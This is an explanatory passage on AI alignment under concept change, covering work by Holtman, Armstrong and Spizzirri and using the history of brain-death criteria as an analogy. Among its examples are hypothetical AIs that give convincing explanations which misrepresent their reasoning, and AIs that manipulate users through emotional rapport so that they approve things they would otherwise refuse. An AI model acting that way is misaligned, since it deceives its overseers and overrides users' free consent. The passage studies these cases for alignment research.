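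Even the link between an agent and its own actions can fail in a learned world model. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman considers an agent whose model includes a copy of the agent's computer. When the agent plans, the model might predict the results of the action the simulated computer would choose instead of the action the agent is considering, and the agent would then misjudge its options. Holtman expects that a preference for simpler models will usually prevent this if the agent has enough data, especially if the data include some random exploration.

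Armstrong thinks concept extrapolation could turn a goal about sensor data into one about the world. He asks Filan to imagine an AI that earns its reward from videos of happy people. The goal of producing such videos always fits the training data perfectly. But an AI with a good model of the world should also find the hypothesis that the videos show real happy people, which fits far better than unrelated hypotheses about stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If designers could rule out the hypothesis about videos, the next best one might be close to what they want. Armstrong says he strongly believes this but hasn't proven it.

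### Retraining and old concepts

Retraining on new data is the usual remedy for distribution shift, and it can also correct a wrongly learned goal. Shah and colleagues used varied coin positions in CoinRun, which worked because the concept of reaching the coin stayed the same. The new levels only made it clearer that reaching the coin was the intended goal.

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) accepts that retraining can correct a distribution shift, which is a change in statistics, but argues that it fails when the concepts themselves change. A capable AI changes the world in which people use words like "helpful" and "fair", and Spizzirri argues that these words then come to mean something different. New preference data would not help, according to the paper, because people still express their preferences in the old vocabulary.

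One of his examples is an AI trained to be transparent, which at the time meant explaining its reasoning clearly. The AI later becomes able to give clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answers. Transparency could now mean clear explanation or faithful explanation, and the original training data fits both. Another is an AI trained to obtain consent, meaning explicit approval. It builds emotional rapport with its users, who begin to approve things they would otherwise have refused. Consent could now mean any explicit approval or only approval free of manipulation.

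The argument holds for data that don't distinguish the two meanings. If people rate only how clear an explanation is, collecting more ratings won't show whether it is faithful. But Spizzirri can describe both meanings, so researchers can collect data about both. For example, they could ask whether raters would accept a clear explanation that misrepresented the AI's reasoning, and most would presumably say no.

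It also isn't obvious that the concepts have changed. Courts have long set aside contracts that people signed under undue influence, so the idea that manipulation can invalidate consent is much older than AI. People had this preference all along and did not mention it, because nobody expected an assistant to manipulate its users. It may still be hard to detect manipulation or an unfaithful explanation, but that is a problem of measurement. (These objections are this reference's own.)

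### When is a patient dead?

The definition of death is a harder test, because new technology made it possible to lose either heartbeat or brain function without soon losing the other. For most of history, a person whose heart stopped soon lost all brain function, and a person who lost all brain function stopped breathing, which then stopped the heart. Mechanical ventilators, which came into wide use in the 1950s, could keep the heart beating for days or longer after the brain had irreversibly stopped working. Around the same time, heart-lung machines allowed surgeons to stop a patient's heart and restart it.

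| | The brain can still function | The brain has irreversibly lost all function |
|---|---|---|
| The heart is beating | Alive | Patient on a ventilator: disputed |
| The heart has stopped | Patient on a heart-lung machine: alive | Dead |

The table has the same structure as the conveyor belt with its red eggs and blue cubes. Using it to test Spizzirri's argument is this reference's own step. Nobody seriously thought that heart surgeons were killing their patients and bringing them back to life. Doctors in 1940 had never met such a patient, but if someone had described the operation, they would almost certainly have called the patient alive. They had an unstated preference that one question would have revealed.

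For patients on ventilators, a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed in 1968 treating the permanent loss of brain function as death. A model law of 1981, which most American states adopted in some form, counts people as dead if they have irreversibly lost either circulation and breathing or all functions of the entire brain. Britain's standard is the permanent loss of brain stem function, and Japan at first accepted brain death only for people who had agreed to donate their organs. New Jersey lets people reject the brain standard on religious grounds. In 2013 doctors in California declared Jahi McMath, a 13-year-old, dead by that standard. Her family moved her to New Jersey, which treated her as alive until 2018.

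Suppose an AI had learned from doctors' judgments in 1940 and been retrained on new ones in 1960. If the records mentioned only pulse and breathing, the new data would have been useless for this question, as Spizzirri predicts. If they also described brain function, the doctors would have disagreed. If 70% had said the patient was dead, a reward model trained on their choices would score "dead" 0.85 points higher than "alive". It would give the same scores if all the doctors agreed and 30% of the answers were careless mistakes, so the scores would not show that people had not yet decided.

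By the late 1980s, retraining would have worked much better in most of the United States, because doctors there shared a legal standard that mentioned the brain. So new data can reflect a new concept, but only after people have formed it. Spizzirri objects to this kind of point that each retraining only replaces one fixed snapshot with a newer one, and the AI keeps optimizing for that snapshot in the meantime. In the case of ventilators, that period lasted more than a decade. The objection becomes more serious if AI changes people's circumstances faster than they can revise their concepts.

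Armstrong also separates preferences that people have not expressed in enough detail from preferences that are not yet defined. More feedback helps with the unexpressed kind. For the undefined kind, an AI needs some way to resolve the ambiguity, and it should know that asking for feedback isn't enough. In practice, an AI could check whether well-informed people give the same answer, and whether they still give it when somebody rewords the question or changes its purpose. Answers about the heart-lung machine would probably pass. Answers about the ventilator might depend on whether the question concerned burial, organ donation or the cost of care. (The check is this reference's own suggestion, and it could mistake a shared prejudice for a settled view.)

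Spizzirri's solution is an AI whose values, and the concepts behind them, keep developing as it interacts with people, though he leaves open whether anyone can build one. Such an AI might have formed its own view of ventilated patients before doctors and legislators did, and its view could have influenced theirs. People would then find it hard to tell whether the AI had learned the new concept from them or they had learned it from the AI.

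A more cautious AI could keep the ventilator running until people decided, since they can switch it off later but can't undo the removal of organs. Even waiting takes a side to some extent. The Harvard committee wanted a new definition partly because patients who would never wake were occupying beds that others needed.
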